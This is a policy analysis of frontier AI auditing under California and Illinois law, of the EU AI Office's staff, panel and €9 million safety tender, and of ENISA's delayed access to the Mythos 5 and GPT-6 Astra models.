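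- **Who is covered:** Auditors of AI systems and models of any size, including frontier models.
- **What the auditor checks:** The internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier version of SB 813 asked whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security.
- **Who may audit:** From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct these audits. An auditor can also apply to become an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a status for which a state agency must develop criteria by 1 January 2028. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses, but the fee must not depend on the result.
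- **Who sees the result:** The audited company. Neither law requires anyone to publish the audit report. The state publishes details of registered auditors, and each IVO reports yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding.
- **What can follow a bad result:** The report must identify deficiencies and, where appropriate, suggest remedies, but neither law penalises the developer for them. In a lawsuit over harm, a court can treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. An auditor that breaks the rules in AB 1405 can lose its registration.

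Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to seek an audit. One made certification a defence in court, and a later one created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. The legislature removed both. This was probably wise while standards were immature, since a superficial audit could have protected a careless company. But demand for IVOs now depends on customers, insurers and other laws. The bill originated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). A Fathom employee also co-wrote the paper by Brundage and colleagues.

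AB 1405 also became weaker in one respect. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. It does bar an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held a responsible role at the company in the matter being audited. When the legislature considered a 2025 version, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that auditing was still developing and expensive, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

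### The White House accord

In the White House accord of September 2026, six large AI and chip companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking the pledge. The words "or evaluator" may allow a company to commission tests of a model without letting anyone examine how the company makes decisions. The pledge could still bring auditors some work before the Illinois duty begins.

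Congress could eventually create a larger market for audits. DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft that would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed verification organisations for audits. Illinois has prepared for this possibility by letting its agency designate federal audit requirements that are equivalent to its own or stricter, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. That process covers only federal rules, so it would not help a developer that wanted to use a European audit in Illinois.

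### American audits as evidence in Brussels

The Commission could already ask a provider for its American audit report under its power to request information. The full report would be more useful than the redacted one, which might leave out details of a security weakness.

Such a report would help most with information security. Brundage and colleagues find that the Code of Practice and the frontier AI laws of California and New York all cover this risk fully. An auditor who had tested the defences around a model's weights for an Illinois audit could give the AI Office much of the same evidence. The report could also help with governance, because the Office needs to know whether a company followed its own release rules.

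The report would be much less useful for assessing the danger of a new model. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws only partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, whereas the Code fully covers both. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois's law largely follows those laws, so its audits may have similar gaps. An audit completed in March would also not cover a model released in June. The Code normally requires external testing before release, so the audit could not replace this testing, though the same firm could do both if it met the Code's criteria.

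Developers would save money if they planned for both sets of rules together. An auditor could collect evidence on security and governance once, then write one opinion on the Illinois requirements and another on the European ones. The AI Office could rely on the European opinion only if it knew the assurance level, what the auditor could not see and which claims the auditor accepted without checking.

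### Room for European auditors

The market for frontier audits is small. If 15 developers, the upper end of the range that the Code's chairs expected, each bought a $1 million audit every year, auditors would earn $15 million a year, enough to employ about 50 specialists worldwide at an assumed cost of $300,000 each. More frequent or deeper audits would support more.

Independence rules reduce the number of firms further. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees raises doubts about the auditor's independence. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%. Fifteen developers would therefore be enough for two such firms. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit for this reason.

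Large accountancy firms could easily comply with the limit, because $1 million is a tiny part of their income. EY, Deloitte and KPMG already audit online platforms in Europe. But these firms also sell advice, and one that helped a developer design its safety procedures could later have to judge them. California prohibits auditors from evaluating work they materially designed, developed or carried out for the company. Accountants can instead meet AB 1405's independence rules by following their profession's standards. Neither this prohibition nor those standards stop a firm from advising a company on one subject and auditing it on another. The Digital Services Act also allows this, because its 12-month ban on non-audit services covers only services related to the matters under audit. The AI Office could go further by counting any recent advisory work for the provider against evaluators' independence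 when it scores them.

European firms could compete for American work, since neither California law requires an auditor to be American. But most frontier developers are in the United States, and American export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some of the information an audit requires. European auditors would probably depend more on demand created by the Code of Practice and the Commission.

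Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for parts of it. Europe would then not need a single firm with every skill. A European accountancy firm could lead, hiring penetration testers to check security and a university laboratory to test the model. Academic researchers would also enlarge the supply of auditors, although many would need training, and some may have worked for a developer or hope to.

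### Private firms or public auditors

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors mainly because governments have trouble hiring enough specialists and keeping up with new models. Private organisations can pay more than governments usually do and can assemble a different team for each audit. An auditor that works for several developers can also spread good safety practices between them. Brundage and colleagues also argue that private auditors would prevent a single government body from holding too much power over AI.

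The argument about pay has limits, because developers compete for the same people and may be able to outbid auditors as easily as they outbid governments. Specialisation also depends on steady demand, which a market with 15 customers may not provide.

A more serious objection is capture, in which auditors come to serve their clients' interests. The paper cites the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about depending on a few large clients. Developers would also normally have a chance to correct problems before the results came out. This makes companies safer, but a run of favourable public reports may then reveal little about what auditors first found.

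Weak standards make capture harder to detect. In January 2026, the field had no criteria for a frontier audit that were both accepted and detailed enough. If two auditors reached different conclusions about the same company, outsiders could hardly tell whether one had been lenient or had asked a different question.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements and an independent body to inspect private auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. This body could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and withdraw the credentials of auditors who did poor work. California's register and its channel for reporting misconduct are a modest start, and the EU could copy them cheaply. Inspecting the audits would be harder, because inspectors and auditors would have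 to come from the same small pool of specialists.

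## The AI Office's staff, advisers and contracted laboratories

The AI Office recruits from the same small pool of specialists as AI developers and private auditors. In mid-2026 it had just over 140 staff, about 40 of them in the unit that deals with the safety of advanced models. It buys technical help from research groups and consultancies through a €9 million tender, and also gets expertise from a panel of 60 scientists and from the Joint Research Centre.

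### Staff, money and computing power

Euronews (2024) reported that in early 2024 the Commission expected the Office to need about 100 people, 20 of them from the Commission's own staff. The Commission had no extra money for them in the EU's long-term budget for 2021 to 2027.

The Office has since outgrown that plan. In June 2026 Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety*, more than 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. A year earlier, in *Answer for question E-001868/25*, Virkkunen (2025) had given a target of 202 full-time posts by the end of 2025. The Office seems to have missed that target by a wide margin, unless the two figures cover different posts.

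About half of the staff enforce the AI Act. At the start of August 2026, the regulation and compliance unit and the safety unit had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The Commission expects to hire about 40 more for these units in 2027, which would bring them to about 110 if nobody left. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that they needed at least 200, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

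Pour Demain, a think tank, concluded that the AI Office's projected staff and budget look inadequate for its enforcement work. It recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph, who reports this finding, does not explain how Pour Demain reached that number, but he gives his own reasons for thinking the Office is under-resourced. The Commission staff who enforce the Digital Services Act had years of experience in competition cases and more colleagues to call on. The Digital Omnibus has also added to the Office's work, which now includes supervising AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators cannot take over the work on general-purpose models because the Office has sole authority to enforce the rules for those models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

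Funding figures are older and less clear. In autumn 2025, Transformer cited an estimate of €46.5 million from the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, but did not specify which years or costs it covered. The Commission does not appear to have published a newer figure, or any figure for the computing power the Office can use in tests.

The computing power the Office needs depends on the model. A provider can run a closed model on its own servers while the Office sends the model tasks, but the Office has to run an openly available model itself unless it rents a service to do so. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes, so a single copy would need two servers, and thousands of test runs would need many copies or a lot of time. The EU's public supercomputers could supply the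 capacity, but the Office would have to keep weapons-related tests secret on machines shared with researchers and start-ups.

### Pay and hiring rules

AI Office job notices in 2025 listed salaries of roughly $55,000 to $120,000, and EU staff pay little tax. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million a year, according to Transformer. The Commission's fixed pay scales leave managers little room to offer an exceptional candidate more. The UK's AI Security Institute can pay above normal civil service rates and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

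The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the July call for the 40 new posts, requires candidates to be EU citizens, know two official EU languages and pass tests set by the EU's personnel selection office. The first contract lasts one year, and extensions can bring the total to six. The citizenship rule excludes many people who learned to test frontier models in American or British organisations. Because of the six-year limit, the Office will keep losing experienced evaluators, some of whom may join companies they used to supervise. The posts are subject to conflict-of-interest rules.

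Nationality may also affect hiring. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that he knew of no fixed requirement to balance staff among the EU's 27 nationalities but thought there was political pressure to do so. The European Commission's *Legal Officer* (2026), a vacancy notice for the AI Office, refers to a list of under-represented member states, which suggests the pressure has some formal basis.

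Hiring is also slow. The Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser in late 2024. In May 2025 a senior official told Euronews (2025) that recruitment was still under way, and the post was still vacant that autumn. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, had become chief scientific adviser. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates for jobs at the Office had accepted other offers while they waited. The 2026 call lets people apply before they sit the tests, which may help a little, but the Commission can postpone or cancel the recruitment if the money is not in the EU's budget for 2027 or its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034.

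The Office has still attracted some strong candidates. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first member, came from Oxford and the research institute RAND, Simon Möller from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the British institute. But a unit of 40 with only a few such specialists in each risk area would have trouble replacing one who left during an investigation.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts held its first meeting shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began. Members serve two-year terms from June 2026, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*, and their backgrounds include frontier development, technical auditing and the study of AI's effects on society. The panel can send alerts, and it also advises on which models belong in the systemic-risk category and how to evaluate them.

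The panel has more members than the safety unit has staff, but most of them presumably have other jobs. If each gave ten working days a year, the panel would supply 120 person-weeks, less than three full-time specialists would. It is therefore better suited to reviewing evidence than to routine testing. For example, if a provider argued that a worrying result came from a badly designed test, a few members could examine the design in a day or two. Members with industry experience would be especially useful for this, although the Commission would need to check their ties to the provider.

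### The Joint Research Centre

The JRC has given scientific support on the AI Act since 2020. Its work on general-purpose models has mostly concerned which models the rules should cover. After the EU's legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the JRC studied the technical provisions with two outside experts and concluded that it needed more research. The larger pool of experts that followed produced six studies, which the editors list in their introduction to Vanschoren's report:

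- thresholds for the computing power used in training;
- how to tell whether a model counts as general-purpose;
- when changes in behaviour turn a modified model into a new one;
- how to identify high-impact capabilities;
- safety benchmarks;
- how widely people and businesses use a model.

The third subject could matter in a dispute over whether a company has released an update or a new model. The studies are advice from outside experts and do not bind the Commission. The editors acknowledge that scientists do not yet agree on many of these questions.

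In February 2026 the journal *Science* published a paper by nine AI Office employees and two JRC researchers, led by Carlos Mougan and Lauritz Morlock. Its question was how evaluations can give useful information about risks without placing an excessive burden on companies. The method, summarised in the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026), adapts proportionality, the principle of EU law that public measures should not go further than their purpose requires. It has three steps:

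- **Suitability:** Does the evaluation provide enough information about a specific risk?
- **Necessity:** Would a less intrusive or less expensive evaluation provide comparable information?
- **Balancing:** Is the information worth the burden?

Suppose the Office wants to know whether a model can break into a company's network. A multiple-choice quiz on hacking takes an hour but may fail on suitability, because a model that knows the theory may still be unable to carry out an attack. A test on a practice network takes two weeks through an ordinary interface, or four weeks if evaluators also use the model's weights to train it further. If the further training reveals nothing new, the longer test fails on necessity, because the shorter one provides comparable information. If it reveals a hidden ability, the Office has to decide whether the extra knowledge justifies the time and the security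 risk.

The paper recommends that researchers who design evaluations record how informative and how burdensome each one is, and compare it with the alternatives. This would help the Commission because it can demand only the access that suits an evaluation's objectives. A provider would find it harder to successfully challenge a demand for model weights if the Office could show that a less burdensome test had missed something important.

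The balancing step is still difficult. Two officials can agree on what a test costs and what it reveals, yet disagree about how much a company should spend to rule out a rare disaster. The Commission's summary gives no formula for deciding this. The paper was written in a personal capacity, so it does not commit the Office to using the method.

### The safety tender

In summer 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* puts the total value of the contracts at €9,080,000. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology.

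The tender has six parts, or lots. Five concern a type of risk, and the sixth concerns software for running tests. For the five risk lots, the tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, asks for similar services, although their scope varies:

- workshops with the Office that produce a model of the risk, realistic scenarios and thresholds;
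- new evaluation tools that only the Commission can use;
- the addition of suitable public tests to the same framework;
- a standard procedure and report template for risk assessments;
- complex evaluations on request, such as red-teaming and uplift studies;
- regular briefings on new models, incidents and testing methods.

In the cyber lot, for instance, a scenario might describe a small criminal gang attacking a hospital. The contractor would divide the attack into steps, identify those a model could take over and propose a threshold, perhaps success in one attempt out of ten. It would then build a practice network to test models against that threshold. The network would have to stay secret so that providers could not train their models on it.

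| Lot | Subject | Known contractors | Particular work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI; GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors | Threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models over three years |
| 2 | Cyber offence | Capgemini (lead), Wavestone, LNE | Risk models, evaluation tools, compliance methods and assessments on request |
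| 3 | Loss of control | None publicly apparent | The shared services |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | FAR.AI as subcontractor; lead not publicly apparent | Red-teaming by FAR.AI, besides the shared services |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes | Technopolis Group | Risk modelling and evaluation |
| 6 | Agentic evaluation interface | None publicly apparent | Software, cloud support and methods for testing models on long tasks with tools |

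The details of Lot 1 come from *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), an announcement by the AI safety research non-profit FAR.AI, and those of Lot 5 come from Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). The tender notice does not give a value for each lot, but an equal split would be about €1.5 million per lot, or €500,000 a year if every contract lasted three years. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a single moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so the contracts can pay for tools and a few demanding evaluations but not for regular in-depth examinations of every provider.

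Contracts also let the Office use people it could not employ under its citizenship rule. GovAI, for example, is a British research centre. SecureBio (2026), which specialises in biological threats, had already won a contract for similar evaluations from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Office therefore gains relevant experience but depends on an organisation that also works for another government. The Office would need to settle who owns each test and whether SecureBio may reuse it.

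### The cyber consortium and mandatory audits

The cyber consortium combines two consultancies, Capgemini and Wavestone, with the Laboratoire National de Métrologie et d'Essais (LNE), France's national laboratory for measurement and testing. Capgemini is responsible for modelling new cyber risks, building evaluation tools, designing methods to check compliance and carrying out assessments on request, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The consortium aims to standardise how evaluators attack models and measure the models' ability to find software flaws. The hope is that private firms will update the tests faster than public bodies could on their own.

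LNE's experience should be useful because cyber tests are hard to reproduce. If one team reports that a model solves 40% of a set of tasks and another reports 55%, the difference could come from chance, better prompts or a faulty practice network. A measurement laboratory can require both teams to record their prompts and network setup, and to estimate the uncertainty of their results.

Neither the contract nor the law provides for mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU, although ITPro also reported that the consortium could lead to them. The tender notice describes support for the Commission in monitoring compliance, evaluating models and requiring measures from providers, all under existing provisions of the Act. The Commission's powers do not include approving releases, and the contract cannot impose new duties on AI developers.

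The external evaluations under the Code of Practice test a model rather than a company and apply only to signatories, so they are not such audits either. The EU would have to amend the Act to make pre-release audits compulsory for every provider.

The consortium could still influence how providers test models before release, even without a new law. If the Office used the consortium's procedures to judge whether a provider had tested a model properly, providers would have a strong reason to run the same tests in advance. But a provider could argue that it had met its duties in another way.

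### Contractors that also sell AI services

Capgemini and Wavestone advise businesses on digital technology, including AI. A consultancy that installs a provider's model for its clients loses business if the Commission restricts that model, so it has a reason to prefer mild findings. It might also learn how the Commission's private tests work and use that knowledge when advising providers on compliance. If it designs the compliance methods, it could favour complicated ones that companies would then pay it to apply.

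There is no public evidence that these risks have materialised at either firm. The risks also vary by task. A consultancy can write a general briefing on new hacking techniques with little danger of bias. The danger is greater when it proposes the threshold at which a model becomes unacceptable, or tests a model that it also sells to clients.

When an expert carries out an evaluation for the Commission under Article 92, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. It is less clear whether this check covers a contractor that only builds tools or organises workshops, even though that work may determine what a later evaluation can find. The Commission could apply the check to that work too and publish the results. It could also require a consultancy to use separate teams for advisory work and Commission work, and give tests in which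 the consultancy has an interest to LNE or another contractor.

Non-profits can also have conflicts of interest. A research group may test models for developers under separate contracts, or rely on a donor with shares in an AI company. The AI Office should ask all its contractors the same questions about income, whatever their legal form.

### How many specialists regular testing would need

A rough calculation shows what it would take for the Office to test every major new model itself. The figures are illustrative. Suppose that providers release 15 models a year and that three specialists spend four weeks on each of the four main risks:

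15 models × 4 risks × 3 specialists × 4 weeks = 720 person-weeks

At 44 working weeks a year, this is about 16 person-years. The next table varies the assumptions. "Repeat tests" means evaluators test half of the models a second time, for instance after a provider strengthens its safeguards. "Tool-building" means four specialists per risk develop tests full-time.

| Scenario | Person-weeks | Person-years |
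|---|---|---|
| 15 models | 720 | 16 |
| 15 models with repeat tests | 1,080 | 25 |
| 15 models with tool-building | 1,424 | 32 |
| 30 models | 1,440 | 33 |
| 30 models with repeat tests and tool-building | 2,864 | 65 |

The first scenario looks feasible for a unit of more than 40 people, but its staff also have to read safety reports, analyse incidents and answer providers. The last scenario would need more specialists than the whole unit has. None of the scenarios includes lawyers, managers or the staff who run secure computers, so the totals can't be compared directly with Pour Demain's 160.

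Contractors could cover part of the work. At an assumed cost of €150,000 per specialist per year, the whole tender would pay for about 60 person-years if none of it went to software or cloud services. Over three years, that is 20 person-years a year, slightly more than the 16 for tool-building in the table.

The yearly average also understates how many specialists the Office would need in busy periods. The average in the first scenario is 16, but if five companies released models in the same month, the Office would need 60 at once. It could keep outside teams on call, or test some models for only one or two risks. The Act does not require the Office to test every model, so it can concentrate on those with new abilities or weak safety reports, provided it has enough staff to identify them.

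### Finland, Estonia and the Dublin summit

In a November 2026 letter seen by Politico, Finland and Estonia called for Europe to have "independent capacity" to evaluate the most advanced models and their risks to safety and security, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted EU-level arrangements for responding to serious AI incidents. Hungary had separately proposed a group of security-cleared evaluators.

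Finland and Estonia argued that Europe could still compete at the frontier. They supported testing but also asked for money for European models, partly to give Europe more influence over AI's future. European developers could also train people who later work as evaluators. But a European model would not give the Office better access to an American one, and the Commission would have to supervise companies it was helping to finance.

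An "independent" evaluation team could sit inside the AI Office or in a separate institute. A team inside the Office would be independent of developers and could use the Commission's legal powers directly, but it would be subject to the Commission's pay scales and to political pressure to help European industry. A separate institute could have its own hiring rules, but it would need a legal right of access or an appointment from the Commission to examine a model without the provider's consent. The press accounts of the letter mention neither a preferred structure nor a budget.

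Leaders of the 27 member states met in Dublin on 13 November for their first summit devoted to AI. Nobody had expected the informal meeting to take major decisions. The leaders heard from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has warned of AI's dangers, and from Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, who urged them to invest more. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for faster adoption of AI, and European Council President António Costa said that Europe should maximise AI's opportunities and control its risks, according to Boursorama (2026).

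Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needed at least €500 billion for "tech sovereignty" and said that it was mobilising about €30 billion for seven large computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The €30 billion is more than 3,000 times the value of the safety tender. Computing centres cost far more than tests, so the ratio does not prove that the tender is too small, but it suggests that Europe could afford a much larger evaluation budget.

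Leaders plan to discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. The negotiations over the EU's budgets may matter more for testing, because the 40 new enforcement posts depend on them.

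## The EU cybersecurity agency's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing two of the most capable American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both companies appear to have given it access voluntarily. ENISA may use Mythos only for defence, which is a different task from checking whether Anthropic complies with the AI Act. The agency had apparently published no results by early December.

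### From the first announcement to access

Anthropic has used the name Mythos for several models. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws. In June it released Mythos 5 to selected partners. It also sold Fable 5, which Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes as the same model with more restrictions. Mythos 5.1 existed by September.

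Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them. The programme began with more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and members could use the model only for defence, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model, but EU bodies had no access.

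In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to another model with strong hacking skills, GPT-5.5 Cyber. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, welcomed the offer, but the Commission had not decided whether ENISA, the AI Office or DG Connect, the Commission's digital policy department, would receive the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the Commission had also held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Regnier would not speculate about access to Mythos and avoided a question about whether the Commission had asked for it.

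That month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen, warning that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asking for ENISA to get access. Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

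Anthropic offered ENISA access after a meeting with the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. When the press reported the offer in June, an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides still had to agree on terms.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Techzine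 reported that only approved American organisations could use Mythos 5.

On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that the agency already had access to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched on 3 September, and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. It is unclear whether any EU body ever used GPT-5.5 Cyber, the model OpenAI had offered in May.

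ENISA received Mythos 5 about three months after its release to selected partners and about 15 weeks after Anthropic's offer. Press accounts give the delay as either three months or five, but the five-month figure counts from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a different model. ENISA waited at most about a week after launch for Astra.

### Voluntary access and the Article 55 error

Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. ENISA has no power under the Act to demand a model for itself. Article 55 sets duties for providers, but The Next Web presented ENISA's tests as an early use of that article, which it said lets regulators examine models. Clubic and TecnoAndroid made the same mistake.

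The Commission has not announced any order for access to either model. Regnier said that ENISA "has been granted access" following "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which suggests an agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had made its offer two months before the Commission had the power to issue orders. The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information less than three weeks before it announced ENISA's access, which left little time to move on to an order on compliance grounds.

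The prospect of an order may still have influenced Anthropic. The Commission had said it would seek access to models if necessary, and its powers took effect during the negotiations. The Commission has not said whether political pressure led to the agreement.

### Testing for defence and testing for supervision

Suppose ENISA asks a model to examine the software hospitals use for patient records. The software has ten known flaws, and the model finds eight of them but also reports 40 that do not exist. A hospital might decide that the model wastes too much staff time. The same result would alarm a supervisor, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works. The supervisor would also want to know whether the model's safeguards block the same request from a criminal.

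The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026) distinguishes testing for defence from evaluation under the AI Act. Testing for defence shows whether a model is suitable for a particular security task, such as finding flaws or responding to an attack. Evaluation under the AI Act assesses the risks a model creates and how well the provider has reduced them. The Commission says the two need different skills and resources, and it plans separate facilities for them.

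| | Testing for defence | Evaluation for supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Can the model help protect European systems? | How dangerous is the model, and do its safeguards work? |
| Main users of the results | Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure | The AI Office and providers |
| Basis for access | The provider's consent | A Commission decision under Article 92, or a provider's agreement with an external evaluator |
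| Planned facility | A secure testing platform run by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, due by the end of 2026 | An EU evaluation capacity, due in 2027 |

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 belongs in the first column because Techzine reports that it is explicitly limited to defensive use. The purpose of its access to Astra is less clear. Commission officials have also sometimes blurred the distinction between defensive use and supervision. In June, Regnier welcomed possible access to Mythos and stressed the need for a clear picture of the model's risks, which sounds more like supervision.

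Testing Mythos 5 for defensive purposes could still help the AI Office. If ENISA found that the model could break into a realistic copy of a power company's network, the Office would have good reason to ask how Anthropic had assessed that risk. But a restriction to defensive use might prevent ENISA from trying to defeat the model's safeguards as a criminal would. It is also not public whether ENISA may share its findings with the Office, or which safeguards were active in the version of Mythos 5 it received. Most European customers would use Fable 5, so a supervisor would need to test that model's safeguards separately.

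### Security at the receiving end

Giving ENISA access to a model that is good at hacking creates risks for both Anthropic and the agency. Someone who took over an ENISA employee's account could use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in other people's systems. ENISA also risks disclosing secrets in its questions. If staff ask a model on Anthropic's servers to check a government's software, the company may receive the code and learn about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

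Both concerns came up in the negotiations. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández cites a source who said the two sides had to agree on a framework for secure access on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that they were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European officials used the model. Data retention could have been another difficulty. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, but it is not known whether ENISA's agreement contains a similar rule.

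The Commission has not published the security arrangements it eventually accepted. In May, Regnier said only that the Commission would take the necessary precautions. ENISA started testing before the secure platform was due. Under the July plan, organisations will use the platform with their own access to models, pay their own costs and choose their own methods. ENISA will control admission and combine the results. The platform will include "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model can attack a copy of a hospital or power station without endangering a real one.

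Testing open-weight models avoids some of these problems. Ofonagoro (2026), in *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating Chinese models on their own secure infrastructure. The agencies don't have to negotiate with the developer and can keep their test questions on their own machines. They still have to provide the computing power and control who uses the models, and they learn nothing directly about closed models such as Mythos.

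### No published results

ENISA's main report on the state of European cybersecurity, published in November, does not appear to contain test results. According to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026), Mythos was a substantial advance in AI's ability to find flaws, but ENISA was still evaluating AI's effect before including it in its threat assessment. That assessment covered the two years to July 2026, a period that ended before ENISA received Mythos 5.

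ENISA has good reason to keep some results secret, since a list of flaws in European systems would help attackers. But it could safely publish how it tested the models, which kinds of task they completed and how often they raised false alarms. Without this information, outsiders cannot tell whether ENISA's access was deep enough to be useful.

### Explanations for the delay

A lack of legal power explains part of the delay. Until 2 August the Commission could not order Anthropic to hand over a model, so the company could decide when and on what terms to cooperate. But OpenAI made its offer in May under the same law, and the British institute tested Mythos Preview by agreement with Anthropic. ENISA also waited more than five weeks after the Commission's powers took effect and still did not get Mythos 5.1.

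An order might not have worked either. Article 92 covers models on the EU market, and it is doubtful whether Mythos 5 was on that market while only approved American organisations could use it. The Commission would have had a stronger case for demanding access to Fable 5. In June, any European order would also have conflicted with the American ban on foreign users.

Anthropic said it restricted Mythos because of the danger of misuse. The restriction applied to everyone from the start, and the European Commission accepts that safety can justify such limits, though it complains that providers do not explain how they choose who gets access. Security concerns are a less convincing reason for excluding ENISA in particular. Anthropic eventually admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, including NATO, and it seems unlikely that all of them were safer recipients than the EU's cybersecurity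 agency. Anthropic declined to comment when ENISA got access, so its specific concerns are unknown.

There is better evidence that Europe was not ready to receive Mythos 5. In May the Commission had not yet chosen a recipient, and in June the EU still had to create a mechanism for secure access. ENISA received Astra in about a week, but it had already worked with GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it probably had an agreement with OpenAI and procedures it could reuse. If so, much of the delay with Mythos 5 came from setting up access for the first time, and ENISA should get the next Anthropic model faster.

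The American government also caused some of the delay. Its ban lasted 18 days, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain after that, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The same report mentions months of disagreement over the type and scope of ENISA's access. Public evidence does not show how much of the summer's delay each problem caused. The delay before late May is easier to explain, because Anthropic had not yet made an offer and the Commission could not force it to make one.

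How much practical harm it did is also uncertain. Glasswing members such as Microsoft could repair widely used software for Europeans as well as Americans, but they had less reason to check software that only European governments use. Earlier warnings also help only if someone acts on them. In an ENISA survey reported by Help Net Security, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

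### Testing after release

According to the reported dates, ENISA received both models after their release, so its findings could not have influenced the companies' decisions to release them. At most, it could advise European organisations on using the models or defending against them. By contrast, the American government, the British institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before it went on sale, according to Anthropic. The company named no EU body among them.

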